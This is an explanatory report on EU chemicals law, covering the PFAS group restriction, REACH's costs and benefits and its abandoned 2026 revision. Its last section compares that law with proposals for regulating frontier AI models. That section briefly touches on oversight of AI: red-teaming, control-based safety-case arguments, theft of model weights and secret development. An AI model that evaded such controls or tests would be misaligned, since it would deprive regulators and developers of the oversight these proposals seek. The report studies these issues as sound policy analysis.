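
The last row comes from *les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21) classés polluants organiques persistants* (2026), a notice of the new rule by the French campaign group Générations Futures.

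Each ban left closely related chemicals on sale. Manufacturers of non-stick plastics replaced PFOA with a group of substances known as GenX, and others replaced PFOS with the shorter PFBS, both cases of regrettable substitution. ECHA put GenX on the Candidate List in 2019 and PFBS in 2020, both on the ground of an equivalent level of concern. Shorter molecules generally leave the human body faster, but they also travel more easily in water and are harder to filter out.

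A company can easily make such a replacement because the law describes the banned substance precisely, and a small change to the molecule takes it outside that description. A rule that named a particular AI model would have the same weakness, since the developer could release a slightly different one.

This approach would also be very slow. If each restriction takes five years and authorities handle ten PFAS at a time, restricting the 1,400 now in use would take 700 years. Real restrictions often cover several related substances, which shortens this a good deal, but companies can also invent new PFAS while the authorities work through the old ones.

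### The auditors' findings

The five-year figure comes from the European Court of Auditors' Special Report 31/2026, *The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)*, published in November 2026. The report covers January 2020 to March 2026. The auditors visited Germany, Greece and the Netherlands and surveyed the authorities for chemicals, food safety and drinking water in all 27 member states. They did not examine the economic effects of restricting PFAS, so the report is evidence on whether the system protects people, but not on what protection is worth paying for.

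The European Court of Auditors credits the EU with being among the first to restrict PFAS. But it found that the procedures are complex and slow, and that they suit PFAS badly because the group is large, has many uses and includes many chemicals with little data. A hazard assessment can take many years and still be inconclusive. Restricting a PFAS takes five years on average, twice as long as the time limits in REACH imply.

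The auditors also concluded that "no data, no market" has remained largely theoretical for PFAS. Most PFAS have no registration under REACH (Huppe, 2026, *EU failing to protect consumers from 'forever chemicals'*). One of these is PTFE, the plastic in non-stick pans, which is exempt because it is a polymer. Many others are probably made or imported in amounts below one tonne per company. Companies break no law in either case, because the registration rules don't cover these chemicals. An authority that later wants to restrict them has to supply the missing evidence.

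Enforcement is also uneven. A third of the member states told the auditors that they had carried out no targeted PFAS checks under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025. The true share is unlikely to be lower, since national authorities had little reason to understate their work, although general inspections may sometimes have found a PFAS by chance. Without checks, the restriction depends on companies being honest and knowing what is in their products.

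Limits on PFAS in food and water make up for only part of this. Huppe reports the auditors' calculation that eating 7 grams of anchovies or 181 grams of eggs could put a person over the tolerable weekly intake if the food contained the legal maximum of PFAS. The auditors describe such limits as a compromise between health and supply. Once a chemical is in the sea, setting the limit at the safe level might force a regulator to take the fish off the market.

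### The proposal to restrict the whole group

In July 2021 the authorities of Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden announced that they would propose a single restriction on all PFAS, and in January 2023 they submitted the dossier. They defined a PFAS by its structure, as any substance with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom (a CF₃ or CF₂ group with no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine attached), with a few exclusions, so a company cannot avoid the definition by shortening the molecule. CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* puts the number of chemicals covered at around 14,000, more than the auditors' 10,000. The counts vary with the definition and the database.

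The case then overran the first three of its four time limits:

| Stage | Time allowed | PFAS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the dossier | 12 months from the announcement | July 2021 to January 2023, 18 months |
| RAC's opinion | 9 months from publication | March 2023 to 2 March 2026, about 35 months |
| SEAC's opinion | 12 months from publication | March 2023 to 19 November 2026, about 44 months |
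| Commission's draft | 3 months from receiving the opinions | Still to come |

The first public consultation ran from 22 March to 25 September 2023 and drew more than 5,600 comments, many of them about uses the dossier had missed or, in the commenters' view, misjudged. The five countries published a revised proposal in August 2025. SEAC agreed a draft opinion on 10 March 2026, and ECHA held a consultation on it until 25 May. SEAC adopted its final opinion on 19 November, which ended almost five and a half years of formal work, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. The authorities had begun collecting evidence more than a year before the formal work started.

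This is slow, but if the Commission acts in 2027, the whole group will have taken about six years, against five for an average PFAS restriction. On that measure, grouping is far more efficient. However, the auditors found that nobody had started a new EU-level procedure against any PFAS since the group proposal, so all further EU protection depended on one very large file. At least two governments, those of France and Denmark, adopted stricter national rules for consumer products rather than wait.

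### Why there is no safe threshold

RAC treated PFAS as having no safe threshold, as the five countries had proposed. It had treated chromium trioxide the same way because of the cancer risk, but its reasoning for PFAS rests mainly on their persistence and does not require every PFAS to be highly toxic.

A simple calculation shows why persistence matters so much. Suppose companies release E tonnes of a chemical a year and nature removes a fixed fraction k of what is present. The stock after t years is

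S(t) = (E / k) · (1 − e^(−kt))

If companies release 100 tonnes of a chemical a year and half of it disappears every year, the stock in the environment levels off at about 144 tonnes. If half of it takes a thousand years to disappear, the stock after 50 years is about 4,900 tonnes and still rising almost as fast as at the start. If companies then halve their releases, the stock of the short-lived chemical drops to about 72 tonnes within a few years, while the stock of the persistent one keeps growing by about 47 tonnes a year.

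If a chemical persists, continued use will eventually push its concentration past any safe limit, and cleaning up soil and groundwater afterwards is very expensive or impossible. A safe threshold for PFAS would also have to hold for mixtures of them and for effects that nobody has studied. The assessors therefore used the amount released as a stand-in for risk, as REACH does for substances that persist and build up in living things. The authorities then had to show that PFAS persist, that companies release them and that existing rules do not stop the releases, but they did not have to show a harmful dose for each of thousands of chemicals.

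According to White & Case's *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward*, RAC found that existing measures are insufficient and that PFAS stocks in the environment are growing, and it preferred a full restriction. Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase* reports that RAC considers a restriction on the whole group warranted on the basis of risk.

One weakness of the method, which industry has emphasised, is that it counts a kilogram of an inert plastic the same as a kilogram of PFOA, although their known toxicity is very different. It ranks uses by how much they release, so it does not show which releases do the most harm.

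### The exceptions

RAC's view was not enough to settle the question, because Article 68 also requires the decision to take account of costs and alternatives. SEAC supported an EU-wide restriction on making, selling and using PFAS, with specific exceptions ("derogations"), according to European Rubber Journal's *PFAS committees back EU-wide restrictions, with derogations* (2026).

The structure of the proposed PFAS restriction dates from the 2023 dossier. A general ban would begin 18 months after the restriction came into force. Uses with substitutes in development, such as food-contact materials in industrial kitchens and factories, would get five more years. Uses with no foreseeable substitute, such as protective clothing against the most serious risks, would get twelve more years. The active ingredients of medicines and pesticides, which have their own approval laws, would be exempt without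 a time limit. For some uses, including electronics and semiconductors, the August 2025 version added a third option that would let companies continue under conditions that limit releases, instead of a ban.

*Second Public Consultation on PFAS EU Restriction Just Started* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that SEAC's draft kept all the exceptions and their lengths from the August 2025 version, although SEAC judged several uses differently from the five countries. It also reports that the ban would cover fluoropolymers, the group of plastics that includes PTFE, unless an exception applied. RAC wanted conditions attached to any remaining exceptions. According to CMS, these were a PFAS management plan for each site, information passed down the supply chain, labels for consumers, and reports of emissions to ECHA.

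In practice, the exceptions put part of the burden of proof back on industry. Once the authorities have justified a ban on the group, a sector that wants more time has to show that it has no alternative, much as an applicant for authorisation does. But the legal burden remains with the authorities, which leaves room for dispute where the evidence is thin. ECHA (2026) told a meeting in June that the five countries had assessed eight more sectors after the first consultation: printing, sealing, machinery, other medical uses, military uses, explosives, technical textiles and broader industrial uses. RAC and SEAC took these into account but did not evaluate them in detail. The Commission will therefore have less scientific advice on these sectors than on the rest, and either side could use that in court.

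### The case against a group ban

Industry's main objection is that the group is too diverse for one rule. Makers of fluoropolymers argue that these molecules are too large to enter living cells and are stable in use, and that pumps, cables, batteries and chip factories depend on them. *The universal PFAS restriction needs an evidence base to match its ambition*, from the public-affairs consultancy FIPRA, adds that the proposal is nearing a political decision while real uncertainty remains. According to ChemSec's *Debunking the PFAS competitiveness report* (2026), an EU-commissioned report concluded that some sectors need unlimited exemptions if Europe is to remain competitive.

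Germany's chemicals strategy of 26 March 2026 calls for a risk-based and differentiated approach, with unlimited exceptions where no alternative is foreseeable and separate treatment for fluoropolymers. LexBlog reads this as a rejection of the group ban on PFAS, which five authorities, including a German one, had proposed.

Environmental groups reply that the objection about fluoropolymers covers only the finished plastic. Factories making it have used and released PFOA and then GenX, and the plastic persists as waste. ChemSec, the campaign group behind the SIN list, says the competitiveness report makes sweeping claims and leaves much out. In *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026), the EEB asks for few exceptions with strict time limits, and for the precautionary principle to settle the remaining uncertainties. An exception with no time limit gives a company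 no reason to look for a substitute, which is a good argument for a review date even where nobody expects an alternative soon.

Both sides cite costs. A Commission study of January 2026 put the cost of PFAS pollution in Europe at €440 billion or more by 2050 (Weizman 2026, *Forever chemicals to cost Europe half a trillion euros by 2050*), and RFI gives €1.7 trillion as the upper end. Food Packaging Forum's *Environmental remediation of PFAS could cost €1.5 trillion says European Commission report* adds that a complete ban by 2040 could save €110 billion. Huppe gives an annual health cost of €52 billion to €84 billion, which over 25 years would come to several times the lower Commission figure, so these estimates must cover different substances or harms. The €110 billion counts only savings on pollution and does not subtract what companies would spend on replacing PFAS.

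The case for the ban is strongest where a use releases PFAS directly and substitutes exist, as in cosmetics, ski wax and most rainwear, and weakest for uses inside sealed equipment that have no known alternative. Objections about chip factories are therefore a reason for well-designed exceptions, but not much of a reason to leave PFAS in consumer goods. Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, has called bans on consumer uses "a top priority for both citizens and businesses". The quick route under Article 68(2) is little help for such bans, since only a few PFAS have the cancer or reproductive harm classification it requires.

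Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the EU legislation was expected in early 2027, and the auditors urged the Commission to speed up the decision within that year without prejudging the outcome. If the EU adopted the restriction at the end of 2027 on the terms proposed in 2023, the general ban would begin in mid-2029 and the twelve-year exceptions would end in mid-2041, twenty years after the five authorities announced their plan.

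## Costs, benefits and the abandoned revision, 2018 to 2026

In October 2020, while national authorities were collecting evidence for the PFAS proposal, the Commission promised to reform REACH as a whole. It abandoned the reform in April 2026. The argument over reform depended partly on the law's costs and benefits, and the Commission had much better figures for the costs.

### The cost of registration

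In its second review of REACH, the *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018), the European Commission reported that companies had spent €2.3 billion to €2.6 billion to meet the first two registration deadlines, compared with a forecast of €1.7 billion. It still judged that the benefits seemed to justify the costs, and it found none of the law's requirements unnecessary.

The cost figures come from company surveys. The estimate for the 2010 deadline was €2.1 billion, with a range of €1.1 billion to €4.1 billion, and the low end is close to the original forecast. Consultants estimated the 2013 figure, €459 million, from the answers of only 86 companies.

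The staff paper behind the review, which the Council of the EU circulated, gives two explanations for the overrun. In one passage, the cause is the money companies paid each other for existing test data, which the forecast had left out because these payments are not a cost to the industry as a whole. In another, the main cause is that companies used computer predictions less than expected. Payments for data cannot explain the whole overrun, because the lower figure of €2.3 billion already leaves out an assumed 11% for them and is still €600 million above the forecast.

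Small firms paid 5% to 25% more per substance than large ones, depending on the tonnage band. One likely reason is that many large companies had learned the procedure in 2010. Nearly a third of the companies surveyed said registration costs had led to the withdrawal of a substance they dealt with. These were mostly speciality chemicals with small sales and low margins, so the Commission saw no major harm at EU level. A small dye maker with hundreds of low-volume products could still lose much of its range.

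### Benefits that nobody has measured

The Commission puts the potential benefits of REACH at about €100 billion, half for health over 30 years and half for the environment over 25. The health figure dates from 2003, three years before the law's adoption, and is based on an illustrative scenario that officials drew up with help from the World Bank and the World Health Organization. The Commission repeated the health figure in 2018 without new measurements.

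The European Commission explains in an annex to the review why REACH's health benefits are hard to measure. Some diseases take decades to appear, and there is no Europe without REACH to compare with. Most diseases also have several causes, and workplace safety laws reduce exposure to the same carcinogens.

The annex therefore relies on indirect estimates, some of them weak. Consultants calculated that registration in the lowest tonnage band returns €10 for every €1 spent. But they assumed that identifying a substance as a health hazard prevents one case of disease a year, and that identifying one as toxic to aquatic life improves one kilometre of water. Another estimate puts the savings from a fall in occupational skin disease at €1.6 billion to €1.9 billion between 2004 and 2013. The footnote that should identify the study reads "NEED TO SAY WHICH STUDY – not clear". The estimate uses data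 from only two countries, and most of the period came before the first registration deadline.

The best evidence of progress is a set of risk scores that researchers calculated for a sample of chemicals as they stood before REACH, and again five and ten years later. The scores, which combine data on toxicity and exposure, fell for workers, consumers and the environment. However, a score could also fall because better data had replaced a cautious guess.

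More time may not solve the problem. In *Towards a more effective REACH legislation in protecting human health*, written for Belgium's scientific committee on REACH, Godderis, De Ryck and colleagues point out that nobody tracks the long-term health effects of a substance once it is on sale. They want independent laboratories to do the testing, though they concede that few could take it on and that tests might take longer at first.

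### What restrictions cost and save

The Commission can compare costs and benefits directly only for restrictions and individual authorisations. For the first 60 authorised uses, it put the value of continued use at €4.6 billion to €6.4 billion a year and the harm to health at €230 million to €340 million. The applicants supplied the assessments behind the estimated value of continued use. Even if these estimates are right, they support the exceptions to the ban but do not show what the ban itself achieved.

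The 2018 review puts the benefits of nine restrictions at €380 million a year and their costs at €170 million. The restriction on chromium(VI) in leather goods, which prevents allergies, accounts for about €350 million of the benefits and about €100 million of the costs. The other eight have about €30 million of priced benefits and €70 million of costs. Several of them protect the environment, but nobody had priced those benefits.

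ECHA's *Costs and benefits of REACH restrictions proposed between 2016-2020* (2021) covers 33 restrictions proposed since 2010. ECHA could put a monetary value on the health benefits of only 12, which it estimated at €2.1 billion a year against costs of €0.5 billion. It concluded that the benefits of restrictions to society are at least four times their costs. But all 33 cost a total of €1.7 billion a year, so the ratio covers less than a third of the spending. Most of the rest pays for cutting emissions by 95,000 tonnes, at about €12 a kilogram. That is far less than the €464 a kilogram that ECHA's socio-economic committee had earlier accepted for a flame retardant, or the €1,649 it had accepted for PFOA.

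These figures are all forecasts that ECHA took from dossiers and committee opinions, and the Commission had not yet adopted some of the restrictions. ECHA turned totals for different periods into simple yearly averages without adjusting for inflation. In several uncertain cases it chose the higher cost or the lower benefit, so the method does not consistently favour the law.

According to ChemSec's *Industry predicted the costs of REACH* (2019), the industry association Cefic first expected the law to cost companies €20 billion to €30 billion. Registration cost far less, at most about €4 billion even using the Commission's worst-case estimate for 2018. But restrictions at €1.7 billion a year would add €17 billion over a decade, so Cefic's total may turn out less exaggerated than ChemSec suggests.

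### Innovation and trade

The main evidence on innovation is a 2015 survey with 566 responses. 35% of respondents said REACH had reduced their capacity to innovate, and 11% said REACH had increased it. Nearly a third had moved research staff to compliance work, while 23% had launched products or services using knowledge gained from it. These are companies' own impressions, and those that felt burdened may have been more likely to reply.

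The number of new substances is a more objective measure, though a rough one. Companies registered about 195 a year under REACH, compared with roughly 140 a year under the old law, which also counted much smaller quantities. ECHA warns that the two series are hard to compare, and the later one may include a few old chemicals that nobody had pre-registered. The Commission nevertheless concluded that the lighter duties below 10 tonnes and the wider research exemption had encouraged new substances. If so, REACH corrected one of the old law's worst faults, which was that it discouraged them.

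Economists also modelled how registration costs affected trade and found a 0.01% drop in EU chemical exports. They drew no firm conclusion because they could not reliably estimate what trade would have been without REACH.

The industry has nevertheless declined. In its July 2025 action plan, the Commission reported that Europe's share of the world chemicals market had fallen by more than half since 2003, and that companies had announced the closure of more than 20 major sites in two years. It blamed energy and raw material prices, weak demand and geopolitical tensions. The decline began before REACH, so REACH is unlikely to be the main cause, but the decline changed how politicians saw the planned reform.

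### What the revision was meant to change

The Commission announced the revision in its Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability of 14 October 2020, part of the European Green Deal. The strategy drew on the 2018 review, which had listed deficient dossiers and the complicated authorisation process among the most urgent problems.

Under the ideas developed over the next five years, registrations would have expired after ten years, and ECHA could have revoked them for inadequate data. Makers of some polymers would have had to register them. The Commission could have used the fast, hazard-based route in Article 68(2) for more kinds of harm. The most harmful chemicals would have faced the kind of essential-use test that lawmakers left out in 2006.

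Companies would also have had to apply a mixture assessment factor, an extra safety margin to allow for people's exposure to many chemicals at once. If a worker's exposure to a solvent were 30% of the safe level, a factor of 5 would have required the company to treat it as 150% and either reduce the exposure or show that its estimate was too high.

By 2025 the Commission's priorities had moved towards simplification and competitiveness. In *Report on the EU REACH rapporteurship*, the Dutch members of parliament Kostić and Koekkoek (2025) found that Cefic had been willing to make concessions on polymers, low tonnages and mixtures a few years earlier, but was now much less so.

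Environmental groups also disliked the ideas for revising REACH that the Commission presented to national officials on 3 April 2025. The European Environmental Bureau objected in *Too little, too late* that the changes would add red tape and delay action on dangerous substances. Campaigners also counted seven of Cefic's ten proposals among the Commission's ideas, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission's proposals for revising REACH regulation* (2025). The overlap does not prove that the Commission copied Cefic, since both wanted simpler procedures.

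### Rejection and withdrawal

On 26 September 2025 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave the draft a negative opinion. IFRA's *REACH revision* (2025), a notice from the fragrance industry's association, cites unnamed sources who said that the Board found the justification and the analysis of competitiveness insufficient. CIRS Group's *EU REACH 2.0 Faces Further Delay Due to Negative Opinion* (2025) also lists problems with risk management, data integrity and compliance costs. The lack of measured benefits may have contributed to the negative opinion, because stricter rules are hard to justify without showing what the existing ones have achieved.

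In October 2025 the EU's national leaders were still calling for a revision to help the chemical industry compete, and the Council repeated the call in December. But on 27 April 2026 Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, told the Parliament's environment committee that the Commission would not reopen REACH. She said that "at a point where we need certainty and predictability, that would not be helpful" (Ranger, 2026, *EU REACH regulation*). VCI, the German chemical industry's association, welcomed the decision and noted that the EU already had some of the strictest chemicals rules in the world.

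Campaigners blamed lobbying. The European Environmental Bureau's *Statement on REACH revision* (2026), published two months before the withdrawal, had already described the Commission's direction as "corporate capture". Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, used the published minutes of senior Commission members' meetings in 2025 to count 93 with industry, only five of which appeared to favour a more ambitious revision. Food Packaging Forum's *Analysis shows ongoing lobbying efforts from chemicals industry against REACH revision* (2026) gives both 19 and 14 as the count for non-governmental groups. Industry opposed polymer registration, the mixture factor, wider hazard-based bans and the essential-use rule.

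The count shows who had access to senior officials, but it leaves out meetings with less senior ones and doesn't measure whether any meeting changed anyone's mind. Outsiders also had little chance to check the Commission's reasoning. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that it asked for the draft impact assessment in November 2022 and received a heavily redacted version. The European Ombudsman later called the Commission's handling of the request maladministration.

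### What the Commission can still change

Roswall said the Commission would simplify REACH through comitology, a procedure in which a committee of member states votes on technical updates. The Parliament and the Council can block changes to the annexes but cannot amend them, as with restrictions. Weizman (2026), in *Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules*, described the plan as excluding the Parliament, which is slightly overstated given this veto.

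In *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), National Law Review expects that the Commission could still ask for more data in the low tonnage bands, but could not require polymers to be registered or rewrite the procedures. The other entries in the table are inferred from where each rule sits in the law.

| Change discussed | Where the rule is | Possible by comitology? |
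|---|---|---|
| More hazard data below 10 tonnes | Annex VII | Yes |
| Data on newly recognised hazards, such as hormone disruption | Annexes VII to X | Yes |
| Digital safety data sheets | Annex II | Largely |
| Mixture assessment factor | Annex I, on safety assessment | Probably |
| Safety report below 10 tonnes | Article 14 | No |
| Registration of polymers | Exemption in Article 2 | No |
| Ten-year limit, or revocation for poor data | Articles on registration and evaluation | No |
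| Hazard-based bans for more kinds of harm | Article 68(2) | No |

The Commission can change how much data a company must provide, but it cannot change the rule that lets the company keep selling when its data are inadequate, which is the weakness that compliance checks exposed. The large number of unregistered imports is a separate problem and partly a matter of enforcement. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a June paper for environment ministers, asked whether closing that gap would need new legislation.

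### Correcting the law after companies have adapted

REACH gave established companies an advantage to protect, because they had already paid for dossiers that never expired, and later registrants generally had to pay for access to the same studies. A ten-year limit on registrations would have made that expense recurring, and a power to revoke them would have put existing sales at risk. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the industry has learned to accommodate the law and exploit its weaknesses, and VCI's praise for the status quo fits that view.

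But adaptation explains industry's opposition to particular changes better than it explains the collapse of the whole revision, because companies wanted changes too, including a compulsory analysis of the regulatory options before authorities act on a substance. High energy prices and the Board's opinion would have made reform difficult under any law.

Several amendments did pass. In 2020 the Commission raised ECHA's quota for compliance checks, using a power that REACH provides. In November 2025, seven weeks after the Board rejected the revision, the EU adopted the "One Substance, One Assessment" package, according to the Council of the EU. The package went through the full legislative procedure but mainly reorganises how EU agencies share data and divide up assessments. Neither change threatened registrations that companies already held.

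In 2018 the Commission amended REACH's annexes to add data requirements for nanoforms, which are very fine particles. The amendment imposed new costs on existing registrants, so their prior investment did not make stricter duties impossible, at least where a committee could adopt them. But most registrants of nanoforms had still not complied by 2026, and the amendment did not stop them from selling in the meantime.

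## Proposals to regulate AI in similar steps, 2020 to 2024

While the Commission was preparing to revise REACH, researchers were proposing rules for AI that shared many of its features, including a register, a size threshold and permission before release. Most based their proposals on the regulation of aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where companies already had to satisfy a regulator before selling or operating anything dangerous. Few had chemicals law in mind.

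The proposals differ most in what a developer may do before anyone has settled whether its model is safe:

| Proposal | What starts the duty | Who has to show what | Default while undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Size, with a lower threshold in dangerous fields | The developer reports what it already knows | Release after registration |
| Licence | Size as a first filter, then assessed risk | The developer shows that it follows safety standards | No wide release without a licence |
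| Approval on the aircraft model | Computation planned for training | The developer proves that it meets each requirement | No training, and later no release |
| Safety case | A major decision, such as release | The developer argues that the system is safe enough | Depends on whether a regulator can refuse |
| Conditional commitment | A dangerous capability found in tests | The developer tests its own model | Development and release continue |

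### The proposals that cite chemicals law

The earliest proposal is a blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (Dodds, 2020), which drew on REACH's "no data, no market" rule and the forums in which registrants share test results. Dodds suggested that companies should register AI systems for certain defined uses, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars, with standard documents, test them under agreed protocols, and share data and costs. The duty would depend on the type of use, regardless of the system's size. Sharing would limit the collection of training data and make bias easier to check. Dodds conceded that few uses might have similar enough data needs to make sharing worthwhile.

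*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites REACH alongside US agencies' registers of medicines, nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. The registry it proposes would require much less than REACH does. Before the public could use a model, its developer would report what it already knew about the model's size, training data, security and test results. The developer would not have to run new tests or wait for permission, because the paper considers safety tests and standards too immature to enforce. In this respect the registry is closer to the EU's 1993 regulation on existing substances, which also collected only the data that companies could obtain.

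A developer would have to register a model that passed any of several thresholds: 10²⁶ calculations in training, 10¹⁴ tokens (fragments of words) of training data, or 10¹² active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses while running). The first threshold would drop to 10²³ for models trained mainly on data from a high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for models that had demonstrably made it easier to cause harm in such a field. REACH likewise set a lower threshold for known carcinogens at its first registration deadline, though McKernon and colleagues took the 10²³ figure from a US executive order's rule for biological models.

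Suppose a developer registers a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations. If the next version uses 1.3 × 10²⁶ and is otherwise similar, the developer reports only its name. If it uses 1.5 × 10²⁶, which is more than 20% above the registered version, the developer must file a full new entry. The developer must also confirm or correct its entries twice a year, whereas a REACH dossier can go unchanged for much longer.

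McKernon and colleagues set these example thresholds high enough to exclude every model deployed before January 2024. That repeats the old division between new and existing chemicals, which left most of that market unexamined. The exemption would probably do less harm in AI, because developers replace their models far more often than chemical companies replace their products. Enforcement would be stricter than under REACH, with businesses allowed to use only registered models and fines based on the developer's turnover. No government adopted the full design, though the EU's AI Act now makes developers notify the Commission of the largest models.

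Other references to chemicals law are less substantial. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of how the AI Act might influence the rest of the world, cites REACH in a note. An undated essay, *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, compares AI with PFAS. It notes that DuPont toxicologists saw signs of harm in rats around 1961 and that the company suppressed the evidence. The comparison is a good argument for making companies hand over what they find, though it does not show that AI is dangerous.

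### Computation as a first filter

Two governments had adopted size thresholds by 2024. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and the US executive order of 2023 required reports on models above 10²⁶. No model had reached the American threshold when McKernon and colleagues wrote. The EU threshold is now law, but President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025.

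REACH uses tonnage as a proxy for exposure, and companies then run tests to find the hazard. Training compute is a proxy for hazard, since models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, but it doesn't indicate how many people will use a model. Compute thresholds also go out of date quickly, because better training methods produce more capable models from the same number of calculations, whereas a tonne of a given chemical is as toxic as it was when REACH was adopted in 2006. McKernon and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to keep adjusting the threshold.

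### Licences

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards, compulsory reporting and, for the most dangerous models, licences. It cited air travel, power generation, medicines and banking as precedents. A developer would need a licence to release such a model widely and perhaps also to train one, since a model could be stolen or used by the developer's own staff before release. The paper cited experimental aircraft and the US rules for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens as precedents for licensing at the development stage.

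"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) treated licences as excessive for the models of that year and justified only when evidence pointed to a sufficient chance of large-scale harm. Reporting would therefore have to come first, so that regulators could tell when that point arrived.

To get a licence, a developer would have to show that it met the safety standards, which would tie release to the assessed risk. If assessors found no severe risk, the developer could release the model freely. If they found severe risks but also safe uses, the developer could release it only with safeguards, such as checks on customers' identities. The developer could not release a model with severe risks that nobody could confidently reduce.

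If a model's assessment was inconclusive, Anderljung and colleagues suggested releasing it with closer monitoring and limits on who could receive its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the model could move to the safe group. A licence on these terms would burden developers less than REACH authorisation burdens applicants, because unresolved doubt would lead to release rather than refusal.

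OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in 2023 that he supported AI licensing. Libertarian groups quickly opposed the idea, and Congress has not enacted it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) described the central debate as whether to regulate AI models or only their uses, with supporters of regulating only uses objecting to "burdensome licensing regimes".

### Approval on the aircraft model

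*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a stricter scheme, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. A firm would need authorisation before training a model above a large compute threshold. It would have to submit technical details, a timetable and a forecast of the model's capabilities, and the regulator would verify its security. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the firm would plan an experiment to meet each one. The firm would run the experiments after training. If the regulator accepted the results, it would set the conditions of release and the firm's continuing safety duties. The firm would bear the burden of persuasion throughout.

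*Certified Safe* draws on the history of drug regulation. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common drug after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. A 1938 law then made firms submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to reject it. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. A short deadline favours the applicant because the regulator has little time to find a problem, and ECHA's three-week completeness check has the same effect. No government has adopted the report's proposal.

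### Carpenter and Ezell's objections

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine the medicines model in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto the next step. The combination leads a firm to test more than it otherwise would, and gives it reason to behave well because it will need approval for its next product too. REACH registration requires testing but does not give the regulator this veto.

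They argue that this works for medicines under conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks:

- A regulator can easily identify a drug, because it is a particular molecule. Developers and their customers can change a model's behaviour by training it further or connecting it to other software, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product.
- Drug regulators know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely they are. Nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong with an AI model, let alone the probabilities. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, but they mostly test what they have already imagined. Stress tests in American housing finance before 2008 likewise left out a severe enough fall in house prices.
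- US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and AI developers face no comparable oversight. Even for medicines, companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years after the FDA approved the drugs in 2008.
- Small or foreign laboratories may develop models out of the regulator's sight. A failed drug on a shelf is also fairly harmless, whereas someone could steal an unreleased model and use it.

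Slightly altered PFAS made it hard for chemicals regulators to define the product. The problem is similar for AI, but worse because customers can alter the product too.

Carpenter and Ezell do not claim to prove that approval could never work, and some of the obstacles have partial answers. *Certified Safe* deals with theft by requiring approval and security checks before training. Secret development is hard while frontier training needs huge data centres, because their operators could report it, but cheaper training would weaken this safeguard. Tests may also improve as regulators gain experience. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug approval took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the US government remove drugs only after they were on sale, and firms did not have to prove that drugs worked until 1962. A lighter regime, such as registration, could teach AI regulators a good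 deal before any move to approval.

They also name the main weakness of learning gradually, which is that the worst harms might be hard to reverse. The objection about measurement is the most serious. *Certified Safe* itself lists the lack of reliable experiments, and of a complete set of requirements, among its unsolved problems. Any rule that tightens as evidence of hazard accumulates has the same difficulty, because it needs tests that can find the hazard.

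### Safety cases

Under a safety case, the developer chooses how to demonstrate safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, after which critics argued that following detailed design rules did not make companies think through the dangers of their own systems. British regulators now require safety cases for railways and petrochemical plants, and must approve one before granting a licence. A system is presumed unsafe until the developer gives convincing arguments that it is safe.

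*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) groups arguments that an AI system is safe into four types. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system can be trusted not to cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. Buhl and colleagues sketch an argument of the first type. They define an unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The developer then argues from tests that its model lacks the necessary capabilities, and must write a new case once further training or better tools have improved the model beyond a set margin. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that the sketch is sufficient, and it is hard to see how tests of a model's abilities could establish so small a probability.

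A safety case moves the burden of persuasion only if somebody can reject it. Buhl and colleagues also describe a version in which developers send safety cases to a regulator that cannot stop a release. That would move only the burden of producing evidence, as registration does under REACH. They acknowledge critics who think safety cases create false confidence, and they find little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Reviewing safety cases also takes many skilled officials. The EU's experience with chromium suggests that this is a serious constraint, although there are far fewer frontier AI developers than chromium-plating firms.

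*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommended a similar sequence for AI law as a whole. Governments would begin with broad principles and close supervision, because nobody yet knew which precise rules would work, and would probably make the requirements more specific over time. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), proposals of this kind shift the burden to developers because developers know more about their models than regulators do. In 2001, the Commission gave the same reason for making chemical companies responsible for assessments.

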